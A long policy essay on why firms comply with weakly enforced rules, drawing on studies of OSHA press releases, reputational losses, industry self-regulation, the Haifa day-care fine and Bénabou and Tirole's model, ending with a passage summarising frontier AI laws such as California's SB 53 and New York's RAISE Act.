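After OSHA issued a press release, other workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. The trade magazine JLC reports that compliance improved by 73 percent, and that nearby workplaces improved more than they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them. Johnson estimates that the agency would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

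The estimate that one press release can replace 210 inspections depends on how many workplaces hear the news. Johnson told Safety+Health that the estimate rests on some assumptions, and that OSHA makes about 311 inspections of other facilities in the same industry within about 31 miles after a release. Many firms can therefore react to one announcement. In an industry with only five firms, a press release could not replace 210 inspections even if every firm reacted as strongly.

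Publicity about a fine also reminds managers that inspectors are active. The paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied cut their discharges after regulators fined another mill in the same state, and OSHA's press releases may have worked partly in the same way, by raising managers' estimates of the expected penalty. But Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were mainly trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. This fits the distinction between trading partners and strangers, because workers trade with the firm and are also the people its violations injure. The American Economic Association's summary of the research warns that press releases may become less effective as unions weaken and local newspapers decline, though workers can now publicise bad practices on social media.

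### Small fines, common violations and captive customers

A firm can suffer a large reputational loss even when its fine is small. In the British cases, the loss was not significantly related to the fine and compensation, and most of the American accounting offenders paid no regulatory fine at all. Customers and investors seem to react to what the firm did, if they learn of it from a credible source, so a regulator who doubles a fine should not expect the reputational loss to double. Polluters' share losses, however, roughly matched their penalties, so a token fine would presumably cause them little loss.

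The size of the fine can still matter if it determines whether the public hears about a violation. OSHA's policy tied press releases to fines of at least $40,000. If Congress had halved the agency's fines and left that threshold alone, many violators would also have avoided a press release. A law with weak penalties avoids this problem if it requires the regulator to publish every serious violation, whatever the fine.

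Disclosure should also hurt a company less when violations are common, because people learn less from it. Suppose investors would take £100 million off a company's value if they knew it was breaking a safety rule. If they think one company in twenty breaks it, they have already taken off £5 million, and proof would take off another £95 million. If they think four in five do, they have already taken off £80 million, and proof would take off only another £20 million. Norwegian inspectors found a permit breach on 79 percent of their visits, so investors would have learned little about a firm from a report of one more breach.

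The British data offer a weak test of this idea. Armour and colleagues thought that each announcement might carry less information after 2007, when regulators became more active. Reputational losses were larger in those years, but much of the increase came from three small companies on London's junior stock market. Publicising common violations may also discourage those who comply only if others do.

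Customers can punish a firm only if they have a good enough alternative. Suppose a customer pays £80 a month for a service worth £100 to them, a net benefit of £20, and the best alternative offers a net benefit of £12. If news of a violation makes the service seem worth £5 less, the net benefit falls to £15 and the customer stays. If a rival offered a net benefit of £18, the same news would make the customer switch. The regressions in the British study and in Karpoff and colleagues' accounting study include no measure of competition, so neither study shows how much smaller the loss is for a firm with few rivals.

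Such a firm still has to raise money and hire people. Karpoff and colleagues found that reputational damage made up a larger share of the loss at firms with more debt, probably because lenders charged them more once their accounts had proved false. There is weaker evidence of the same pattern at firms that spend on research. Employees may have more choice than customers, especially if their skills are scarce, and the workplace-safety evidence suggests managers will spend money to avoid provoking them. But those employees were protecting themselves from injury, and none of these studies shows whether staff would react as strongly to a violation that endangered only strangers.

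## How firms turn a rule into behaviour, or into paperwork

Most of the evidence on duty and expectations comes from students, taxpayers and voters, who each decide alone and bear the consequences themselves. In a company, shareholders pay for the filter or the fine, while several employees share the decision and may disagree. A firm's N, the value it places on obeying, therefore depends on which employees care about the rule and how much power they have.

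### How a rule travels through a company

Suppose the factory that needs a $100,000 filter belongs to a large company. Its lawyers first decide whether the rule covers the plant and what equipment would satisfy it. If they read the rule narrowly enough that a $15,000 filter satisfies it, the company will consider itself compliant, whatever the legislators intended. A compliance manager then writes the procedure. She can buy the filter if she has her own budget, and she can stop production until it is installed if she has a veto. If she can only advise, she has to persuade a plant manager whose bonus depends on output. Engineers may run the filter properly or bypass it on nights when it slows the line. Executives tend to get involved when complying would delay something valuable, and they then weigh that visible delay against a possible fine.

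The rule can fail at any of these points without anyone comparing the cost of complying (c) with the expected fine (pF). *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) cites a survey in which American environmental lawyers blamed violations far more on the number, complexity and constant revision of regulations than on the cost of complying. The lawyers may prefer an explanation that makes their clients look better. But if some firms break rules that would be cheap to obey, a larger fine will change their conduct only if it leads someone to check whether they are complying.

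### Where a small fine can have a large effect

A violation that risks only a mild fine for the company may put an employee's job at risk. Suppose the plant manager would earn a $2,000 bonus for not buying the filter, but sees a one-in-ten chance that the violation will be discovered and he will lose a job worth $100,000 to him. His expected loss is $10,000, five times the bonus, although the company would still gain $80,000 on average by violating. If he expects to move to another plant before anyone inspects this one, he has an incentive to skip the filter and take the bonus.

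American courts do punish individuals. Thornton and colleagues describe the district manager of a Californian treatment plant who let wastewater bypass a chlorination stage and tampered with the monitoring on 473 days. He got five months in prison, five months of home confinement and a $3,000 fine. Some of the environmental managers the researchers interviewed worried more about losing their jobs or being disciplined by their employer than about legal penalties.

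Certification works the same way. An executive who must sign a statement that the filter is running has a reason to find out whether it is, as long as signing a false statement carries a penalty and someone might check.

Internal reporting raises p. Suppose an inspector has a one-in-ten chance of discovering that the filter is missing. Six employees also know, and each has a one-in-ten chance of telling the regulator. If all seven act independently, the chance that at least one exposes the violation is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent. The expected penalty rises from $20,000 to about $104,000, which makes installing the filter cheaper than violating the rule, even though the fine hasn't changed. Colleagues who fear the same boss will not act independently, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

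Staff who refuse to help break a rule can cost the firm money even if the regulator never gets involved. If engineers won't run a line that earns $20,000 a day until it has a filter, five days of refusal cost the firm $100,000, as much as the filter. Thornton and colleagues note that the people in charge of compliance are often engineers or safety specialists with a professional sense of duty, but did not measure how often such people refuse.

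### What managers know about other firms' penalties

Deterrence also requires someone in the firm to know about the penalties. To find out whether anyone did, Thornton and colleagues chose eight serious cases the EPA had publicised in 2000, then telephoned the person responsible for environmental compliance at facilities in the same industry and state as one of the cases. They reached 233 facilities, 80 percent of those they called.

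Only 42 percent of these officials recognised the case from their own industry, though 89 percent could recall at least one fine on another company in the past year or two. The median number they recalled was eight for the whole country, although regulators in Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. Most of those who guessed the fine in their industry's case guessed about a tenth of the real amount. But the median official thought a violation of that kind had a 70 percent chance of being detected. Managers' errors about the size of fines (F) may therefore offset their errors about the chance of detection (p).

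Even so, 63 percent said their firm had at some point acted on news of a penalty elsewhere. Most had reviewed their programmes, and about a third had installed new equipment. Officials were more likely to report action if their firm was larger or if they could describe particular cases. They were no more likely to report it if they thought detection and a fine more likely, or if they expected a larger fine.

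Thornton and colleagues conclude that news of penalties against other firms mainly reminds firms that already intend to comply to check whether they do. It also reassures them that rivals who cut corners get caught, which matters to firms that are willing to comply as long as others do. Shimshack and Ward found that American paper mills cut their discharges after regulators fined a neighbour. A reminder could explain part of that drop, even if the mills' managers did not become more afraid of fines.

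The survey is weak evidence against fear as a motive, however. It compared officials' current beliefs about risk with anything their firm had ever done, and its risk question concerned a hypothetical violator rather than their own plant. Officials may also remember a case better because their firm acted on it. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* instead gave environmental managers hypothetical choices and found that they responded equally to the size and the likelihood of a fine.

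Managers can also take enforcement for granted without following individual cases. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers at electroplating and chemical plants and found that the general impression left by years of inspections and penalties mattered far more than any single case. Small and medium-sized firms worried about deterrence much more than large ones did. A new regulator has no such history, and Thornton and colleagues warn that news of individual penalties may matter more in the early years of a programme.

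### The social licence of a pulp mill

Some firms spend money to meet demands that go beyond the law. In *Social License and Environment Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through about 70 interviews. Managers said that besides legal permits and the approval of investors and customers, they needed a "social license", meaning the acceptance of neighbours, campaigners and the wider public. After receiving 300 to 350 complaints a year, one mill had spent $13 million on odour control that the law did not require.

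That was over-compliance, so it is only indirect evidence about obeying a weakly enforced rule. But neighbours and campaigners also treated permit violations as a sign of bad faith, and some companies feared enforcement more for the publicity than for the fine. In New Zealand, a law let neighbours challenge a mill's permit and delay new projects, possibly for years. Another mill faced the much higher cost of barging its waste elsewhere because of opposition to its dump.

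These costs may be compatible with the finding that polluters' share prices fall by no more than their legal penalties, because a blocked permit may cost a firm money long after the news of a violation.

Two mills in the same American state, subject to the same regulations, suggest how much location matters. The cleaner mill was on the waterfront of a fairly large city with several active environmental groups, while the dirtier one was the main employer in a small company town. Lack of money doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the dirtier mill belonged to a larger corporation with above-average profits. But this is only one pair of mills, and Gunningham and colleagues could not measure how intense the social pressure was.

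Managers also responded differently to similar pressure. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, sorted the same mills into five types, from "environmental laggards" to "true believers", based on how actively managers looked for problems, how they responded to outsiders and whether they had built routines such as audits and training. The researchers rated the mills before analysing the pollution data, so the data could not influence the ratings. They concluded that tightening regulation had greatly reduced pollution and narrowed the gap between mills, while local pressure and management style accounted for much of the remaining difference. The study covered only 14 mills, three of them chosen for their excellent reputation, so the relative importance of these causes is uncertain.

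### When commercial pressure wins

Investors and customers usually limit how far a firm goes beyond what the rules require. Champion, an American paper company, spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, and cut chlorinated pollutants far below the level the EPA later required. Pulp prices then fell while the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it in 1999. A Canadian firm invested early in pulp made without chlorine, but customers would not pay extra for it. The firm lost money and replaced its managing director.

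Pulp is a commodity, so a mill that spends more than its rivals can't recover the money by charging more. Gunningham and colleagues found that companies hesitated to make very costly improvements unless regulation assured them that competitors would have to do the same. A rule with a token fine gives no such assurance. The same researchers later studied American road haulage and concluded that social norms and pressures were not enough there (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009, *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*).

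Commercial pressure can weaken a compliance unit even if no executive decides to break the rule. A manager who spends her budget on an expensive improvement that brings in no customers will find it harder to get money for the next one.

### Chemical makers who assessed themselves

Competitors might police one another if they all fear the same loss of public trust. American chemical makers tried this after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 their trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. It set out more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress in an annual report that the chief executive signed. The programme did not require outside verification. One board member described the association's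 approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme changed conduct. They used the toxic releases that 3,606 chemical plants had to report to the EPA between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by how dangerous it was. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, and calculated how much each company improved from year to year.

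Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join the programme. Simply comparing members with non-members would therefore have made the programme look harmful even if it did nothing, so King and Lenox looked at improvement instead. They found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster. Lenox went further in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole.

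The measure covers only routine emissions, but the programme also dealt with accidents, transport and workers' safety. Non-members may also have copied good practices from members, which would hide some of the benefit. Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that shared norms, meetings and a chief executive's signature are enough by themselves.

King and Lenox describe how such a scheme can go wrong. Some firms adopt the outward form of a standard, such as a policy, committee and annual report, without changing the conduct it was meant to change. This symbolic compliance need not involve deceit, since managers may believe that a new procedure will be enough. But it can hide bad performers, because outsiders find it harder to tell firms apart once they all publish similar documents.

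### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American nuclear utilities set up a much more demanding scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) transcript, one of INPO's founders told the commission that the industry had equated safety with complying with regulations. INPO monitors plants' operating data and sends teams to inspect the plants. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, describing INPO's reviews as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

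INPO is formally voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, partly because they share risk. In NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the US government attributes members' support to their recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the others. They also have a financial stake in one another's safety. Devanney's blog post *Why is INPO far more effective* argues that federal liability law makes the plants insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho reports more cautiously that insurers use INPO's standards as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what premium.

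A regulator also backs the scheme. King and Lenox record that INPO had twice given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Two referrals are few, but losing a reactor for months costs a utility far more than most fines would. INPO's peer review is therefore a poor example of compliance without sanctions. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman told Claims Journal (2010) that the body would supplement strong federal regulation.

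It is hard to establish how much safer INPO has made the plants, since no American utility stayed outside it and could serve as a comparison. Membership can also pay for itself. Camacho cites research from 1998 linking INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns, and an INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. To the extent that INPO's advice prevents shutdowns, c is lower than it looks and there is less excess compliance to explain.

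New entrants have seen none of these savings and seem less willing to join. Only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's supplier scheme in April 2026. Several said they might join later, and insurers may press them to once they have reactors to insure.

### Britain's modern slavery statements

The UK Modern Slavery Act of 2015 shows what firms do when a law requires a document and nobody enforces it. According to the UK government's *Transparency in supply chains*, businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement of their steps to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. The Act suggests topics for the statement but does not require any of them. DWF's *Modern slavery nearly a decade on* points out that a firm can even comply by stating that it took no steps.

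The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act missed opportunities and urgent lessons* draws on more than 16,000 statements collected over five years. It reports that 40 percent of companies persistently failed to comply and that none received an injunction or administrative penalty. An independent review of the Act estimated that over a third of eligible firms were not complying.

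So roughly 60 percent complied although the expected penalty was close to zero. This is excess compliance, but only a small amount, because the legal minimum costs so little. If a statement costs £5,000 to write, a firm that publishes one has shown that N + qL is worth at least £5,000 to it, but not that it would spend £500,000 on inspecting suppliers. *Significant reforms to modern slavery reporting requirements*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, attributes compliance mainly to investors' social and environmental criteria and to outside scrutiny, which would place most of the motive in qL.

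An analysis of statements by Britain's 350 largest listed companies, published by the technology trade body techUK (2026), scored formal compliance and evidence of action separately and found a gap of 53 points. The gap was widest in technology, at 64 points. Technology companies scored 22 percent on average for evidence of due diligence, meaning checks for slavery in their supply chains, compared with about 37 percent for all the companies. These scores depend on what firms chose to write, so they would be too low for a company that inspects its suppliers but describes the work badly, and too high for one that describes inspections it never made.

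In 2026 the government proposed making the content of statements mandatory and adding financial penalties, according to Linklaters' *ESG quick guide UK Modern Slavery Act 2015 modern slavery statements*. Travers Smith, in *Modern Slavery Act*, expects significant penalties to change how many organisations approach reporting. Penalties could increase the number of statements and the topics they cover. But if officials check only the documents, a firm can avoid the penalty by improving its statement without changing its conduct.

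### How an outsider can detect symbolic compliance

The best test of whether a rule changed behaviour uses records that the firm did not write to show compliance. King and Lenox could compare Responsible Care's promises with members' toxic releases because a separate law required plants to report those releases. If they had relied on members' annual self-assessments, they would have learned mainly how companies filled in the forms. They also needed figures from before the programme began and from companies that never joined, because members' emissions might have fallen without the programme.

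When no such records exist, an outsider can look for decisions that the rule changed. Kagan and colleagues found that managers' accounts of what they had done about particular problems were the best guide to their attitudes. At the factory, an outsider could ask whether the compliance manager has ever stopped the line, who overruled her if she tried, and whether her budget was cut in a bad year. Specific answers are easier to check than a policy because they can be compared with invoices, production logs and what other employees say.

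If a safety officer has never used her veto, the plant manager may be dropping unsafe plans because he expects her to block them, or she may be approving everything because she expects to lose. Early drafts can distinguish the two cases. If the veto has force, engineers will have changed or abandoned some plans before they reached her, rather than sending them all through unchanged for her signature.

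## Whether the effects depend on the size of the penalty

Anyone setting a fine needs to know whether changing it would strengthen or weaken a firm's other motives for obeying. In the extended condition, c ≤ pF + N + qL, raising the fine F always increases pF, but it may also change the extra motive, N + qL.

### Four compliance curves

The extra motive may be equally strong whatever the size of the fine. It may exist only when there is a fine, if people ignore rules that carry no penalty. It may grow with the fine, if people take a large fine as a sign that the violation does serious harm. Or it may shrink as the fine grows, if people see the fine as a price and feel they owe nothing more once they pay it.

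The filters for the ten factories cost $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $100,000. Suppose the extra motive is usually worth $30,000 to each owner. The table shows how many factories would then comply at each expected penalty.

| Extra motive | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple deterrence) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Always $30,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
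| $30,000, but only if there is a fine | 0 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| $30,000 plus half the expected penalty | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| $30,000 without a fine, nothing with one | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A constant motive adds three complying factories at every penalty size, even when there is no fine. A motive that depends on having a fine adds the same three, but only once there is a fine, however small. If owners take a larger fine as a sign of greater seriousness, compliance rises faster as the penalty grows. If they treat the fine as a price for breaking the rule, compliance drops when the fine is introduced and doesn't exceed its original level until the expected penalty reaches $40,000.

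The price effect can also be gradual. If each dollar added to the expected penalty reduces the extra motive by less than a dollar, a higher fine still raises compliance, but by less than it would if the motive stayed the same.

Comparing two fines is not enough to tell these cases apart, because compliance rises by four factories in every row of the table when the expected penalty rises from $20,000 to $60,000. A researcher would need to observe the same rule with no fine, a token fine and at least two larger fines, while keeping the chance of detection and the publicity fixed.

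The fines also have to be lower than some people's cost of complying. Everyone in Tyran and Feld's game had the same cost, and the severe fine exceeded it. Near-full compliance with the severe law is therefore almost no evidence of duty, and only the results under the mild sanction are informative.

### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents were late. The contract specified no consequence for lateness.

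After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late, and added it to the monthly bill. Twelve weeks later they cancelled it without explanation. The table gives average weekly late arrivals per centre, calculated from each centre's published figures.

| Centres | Before the fine | First four weeks of the fine | All twelve weeks of the fine | After the fine |
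|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled after the daycare centres introduced the fine and stayed high after they removed it. With about 34 children per centre and five pickups a week for each child, this means parents still came on time for roughly 90 percent of pickups, down from 95 percent.

One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that parents saw the teachers' extra time as a favour before the fine and as a service for sale afterwards, so they no longer felt guilty about using it. In the extended condition, N fell by more than the 10 shekels that the fine added to pF.

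The other explanation is that, before the fine, parents limited their lateness out of fear rather than guilt. They may have thought a centre would expel their child if they were late too often. If a parent thought each late arrival carried a 5 percent chance of a consequence as bad as losing 400 shekels, the expected penalty was 20 shekels. Once the centre announced a fine of 10 shekels and did nothing worse, the parent could conclude that lateness would cost at most 10, half the earlier expected penalty.

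Both explanations fit the rise, and Gneezy and Rustichini say their data cannot rule out either. The second more easily explains what happened after the fine was removed, because parents who had learned that the centre was lenient had no reason to forget it. The first explains it only if people keep treating something as a commodity after it no longer has a price.

The two explanations have different implications for regulation. If parents were reacting to information, a centre could have avoided the problem by threatening to expel children whose parents were repeatedly late. If they had stopped feeling guilty, that threat would deter them but wouldn't restore the guilt.

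### How well the result has held up

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the study had been carried out as described. He found that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records, and he was not allowed to talk to the teachers (Rubinstein 2005, *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'*, quoted in Bet On It's *Revenge of the Game Theorist*).

The draft of *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) also differs from the published article. The draft covers eleven centres, seven of them with a fine. The published article omits one of these seven, where late arrivals averaged 6.25 a week before the fine, 6.3 during it and 5 afterwards. The researchers say in a footnote that they left out two centres with incomplete records, although the draft gives averages for this centre in every period. With it included, late arrivals at the fined centres still rise, averaging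 7.8 a week before the fine, 14.9 during it and 16.8 afterwards.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) answered Rubinstein with a new study of ten centres over 18 weeks. This time the managers agreed that Rubinstein could call them. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a 10-shekel fine, and rose further after the fine ended. It stayed constant in the other four. They also recorded each family separately and found the biggest increases among families that had often been late before. The second study makes a fluke less likely, but the same researchers ran it and published it only as a short note.

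Later online survey experiments found the opposite. Respondents read either a version of the day-care story or a question about reporting income for tax, with one of two fines or a message about social norms. The fines reduced the lateness and tax evasion that respondents said they would commit, with little sign of crowding out, and the effect disappeared when the fines were removed. These results suggest that people generally don't expect to react as the parents in Haifa did, but they don't overturn the field studies, because people may not predict their own lateness accurately.

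Neither field study tried a larger fine. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and mention that many American centres charge more, in proportion to the delay, and seem to have few late parents. In a separate experiment, they varied the size of a reward. They gave students 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test, and promised some groups an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer. The group offered 0.1 shekels did worse than every other group, including the one offered nothing extra. This matches the dip in the price curve, but for payments rather than fines.

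### What obeying reveals about a person

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, use a mathematical model to show how a fine can change the reputation people gain by obeying. In simplified form, a person will

comply if v + y + m(H − S) ≥ c.

Here v is the value the person places on doing the right thing, y is the expected fine avoided, and c is the cost of complying. Others cannot see v, so they judge people by whether they comply. H is the average v of those who comply, S is the average v of those who don't, and m measures how much people care about being judged. Bénabou and Tirole call the esteem gained by complying honour and the esteem lost by not complying stigma. Esteem may be pleasant in itself, which makes it part of N, or bring in business, which makes it part of L.

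Suppose m is 1 and ten factory owners each face a cost of 12 (in thousands of dollars) and value compliance at 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9. If the two most public-spirited owners comply, H is 8 and S is 4.25, so complying earns 3.75 in esteem. For the owner who values compliance at 7, that makes a total of 10.75, so a fine of 1.25 is needed to match the cost. The other rows are calculated the same way.

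| Owners complying | Average v of compliers (H) | Average v of violators (S) | Esteem gained by complying | Smallest fine that sustains this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.00 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 7.00 | 3.67 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 6.33 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| 8 | 5.75 | 2.00 | 3.75 | 4.25 |

Each pair of owners values compliance at 1 less than the pair before, so without esteem the fine would have to rise by 1 to bring in each new pair. With esteem, the fine must rise by 1.42 to move from two compliers to four, because complying sets an owner apart less as more owners do it. It must rise by only 0.58 to move from six to eight, because the few remaining violators look worse. A fine therefore partly crowds out the reputational motive when few people obey and reinforces it when most do. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that even a symbolic fine can change behaviour a lot where obedience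 is normal and visible.

Punctuality at the day-care centres was 95 percent, so by this reasoning the fine should have worked unusually well. In the basic model, a higher fine never reduces compliance. Bénabou and Tirole note that it can do so only if people differ in more than their public spirit. If some parents care much more about money than others, coming on time after a fine is introduced may show only that a parent is thrifty, so punctuality earns less respect.

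### What a fine reveals about the lawmaker's knowledge

People may also use the size of a fine to infer what the lawmaker knows and they don't. If they think the lawmaker knows how much harm a violation causes, a large fine suggests serious harm and gives public-spirited people more reason to obey, which produces the steep curve. A large fine discourages conditional cooperators if they think the lawmaker knows how willing others are to obey, because it suggests that few would do so voluntarily. Bénabou and Tirole find that a lawmaker should set a tougher fine than usual to convey the extent of the harm, and a softer one to convey that most people already behave well.

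They describe a 2013 experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele that supports the discouraging effect. Pairs of players did best if both made an effort. When the experimenter imposed a substantial sanction for shirking, players tried harder and expected their partners to do the same. When a third person who had watched the previous round chose to impose the same sanction, players who had been making a high effort expected less effort from their partners and reduced their own, because they could take the choice as evidence of how their partners had behaved.

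Bénabou and Tirole also report evidence from the COVID-19 lockdown in Britain. After the government introduced it, many more survey respondents believed that most people approved of social distancing. This change in beliefs, rather than the weak enforcement, was associated with people moving around less. That suggests announcing a rule can change behavior even if the fine contributes little, although fear of a worsening epidemic could have changed both beliefs and movement.

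Even the harshest penalties can be less effective on people who do not identify with the authority. Bénabou and Tirole cite research by Daniel Chen on the British army in the First World War, which found that executing deserters deterred absences much less among Irish soldiers than among British ones, and may even have increased absences among the Irish.

### Small fines with and without a message

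The day-care study could not separate the effect of the fine itself from the effect of what parents took it to mean. Romaniuc tried to do so in a public goods game by presenting the same kind of small incentive in different ways. When a statement of what players ought to do accompanied the small fine, contributions rose only temporarily. The increase lasted when there was no such statement and the instructions presented the fine as a mere change in price. Messages about moral behaviour without a fine did not raise contributions.

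Romaniuc's explanation is that telling people what they ought to do draws attention to those who don't do it, which undermines conditional cooperation. A neutral price sets no standard for others to fall short of. On this account, treating a fine as a price helped in the laboratory but hurt in Haifa. The results may differ because there was more cooperation to lose in Haifa, where nearly all parents were already punctual without a fine, than in a repeated public goods game, where contributions usually decline anyway.

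The failure of messages conflicts with Galbiati and Vertova's finding that a required minimum raised contributions even without an incentive. A specific number may guide people better than a general appeal, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

Under liability law, a violator pays for the harm done instead of a fixed fine. Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2017), in a paper also called *Laws and Norms*, let participants choose actions that benefited themselves but might cost strangers money. Some faced no law. Others faced strict liability, which makes people pay for any harm they cause, or a negligence rule, which makes them pay only if the action does more harm than good. Each rule was either perfectly enforced or enforced so weakly that breaking it was still profitable.

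Suppose an action earns someone 10 and costs a stranger 6. Strict liability requires a payment of 6, while the negligence rule requires nothing because the total gain is positive. If the action earns only 4, both rules require the payment. Deffains and colleagues found that liability rules strengthened pro-social behaviour and that strict liability seemed to do so more. One possible reason is that a negligence rule marks some harmful actions as acceptable. Here too, the results depend on which actions the rule treats as wrong as well as on the penalty for breaking it. But the experiment had only two levels of enforcement, so it cannot show the shape of the relationship between enforcement and behaviour.

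### Fine, detection and publicity

Studies of "stronger penalties" often change different things, so results for one may not apply to the others. The day-care centres changed the fine while detection was certain. Deffains and colleagues changed how reliably the rule was enforced. The Bavarian church letters changed the threatened chance of an audit, and the press releases about American workplaces changed the publicity while fines stayed almost the same.

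For the factory with a one-in-ten chance of a $200,000 fine, doubling either the fine or the chance of detection adds $20,000 to the expected penalty. But if the public hears of violations only from the regulator, and exposure would cost the factory $250,000 in orders, doubling the chance of detection also adds $25,000 to qL, while doubling the fine adds nothing to it unless a larger fine attracts more attention or makes the violation look worse.

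A small fine with more frequent detection may also be easier to mistake for a price. A parent who pays 10 shekels for every late pickup, on the same bill as the fees, is paying something close to a tariff, unlike a firm that faces a rare prosecution and a public finding of guilt. None of the studies tests this directly.

The chance of detection also does not depend on the regulator alone. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, Acemoglu and Jackson model a society in which detection depends partly on people reporting one another, and therefore on whether they accept the law. If employees thought a fine of $400,000 excessive and half of those who would have reported the factory kept quiet, the chance of detection could fall from one in ten to one in twenty, and the expected penalty would still be $20,000.

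### What the evidence covers

Few studies vary the fine over more than two positive levels, and none described here does so while measuring each firm's compliance costs and keeping detection and publicity fixed. The Bavarian letters used three audit probabilities but the same tax and penalty. Economist Writing Every Day's *New evidence on the effects of legal financial obligations* (2024) describes research that found no effect on later convictions from nine increases in fines and fees, four of $65 or less and five of $200 or more. That research followed people who already had convictions, so it measured how owing more money affected them and is weak evidence of how the threat of a fine affects others.

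For this reason, the third column below is much less certain than the second. A regulator can be fairly confident that some compliance would remain if the fine were small, but not that this compliance would stay the same as the fine rose.

| Mechanism | Does it need a penalty? | Does it grow with the penalty? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence left out of the estimate | Yes | Yes | Strong for income reported by third parties, moderate for polluters |
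| A stated requirement | No | A weak incentive seems to reinforce it; little is known about larger ones | Moderate, from laboratory games, where it often fades |
| Expectations about others | No | Either way, depending on what people infer from the fine | Moderate, mostly from laboratory games |
| Consent through a vote | Unclear | Unknown | Weak, mainly one small experiment |
| Duty to obey | No | No sign of it; audit threats did not noticeably reduce voluntary payments | Moderate, mainly from a small church tax |
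| Reputational loss | No, but it needs credible exposure | Not in British financial cases; polluters' losses roughly match their penalties | Strong when customers or investors are the victims, weak when strangers are |
| Employees' careers and internal checks | Someone must face a personal consequence | Probably, if executives notice | Weak, mostly interviews and surveys |
| The fine as a sign of serious harm | Yes | Yes, in theory | Very weak |
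| The fine as a price, which reduces compliance | Yes | A large enough fine should outweigh it | Mixed: two field studies by the same researchers, contradicted by surveys |

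## What frontier AI laws require and what breaking them would cost

A $1 million fine may be enough to make an AI company file a report but not postpone a release. How severe a frontier AI law is therefore depends on which duty the company is considering breaking. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all passed laws with fines for developers of the most capable models.

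### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, came first. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies if so, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. It must address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass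 destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

With each new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

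New York and Illinois copied most of this. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also creates an office, funded by the large developers, within the state's financial regulator. The office can add reporting rules.

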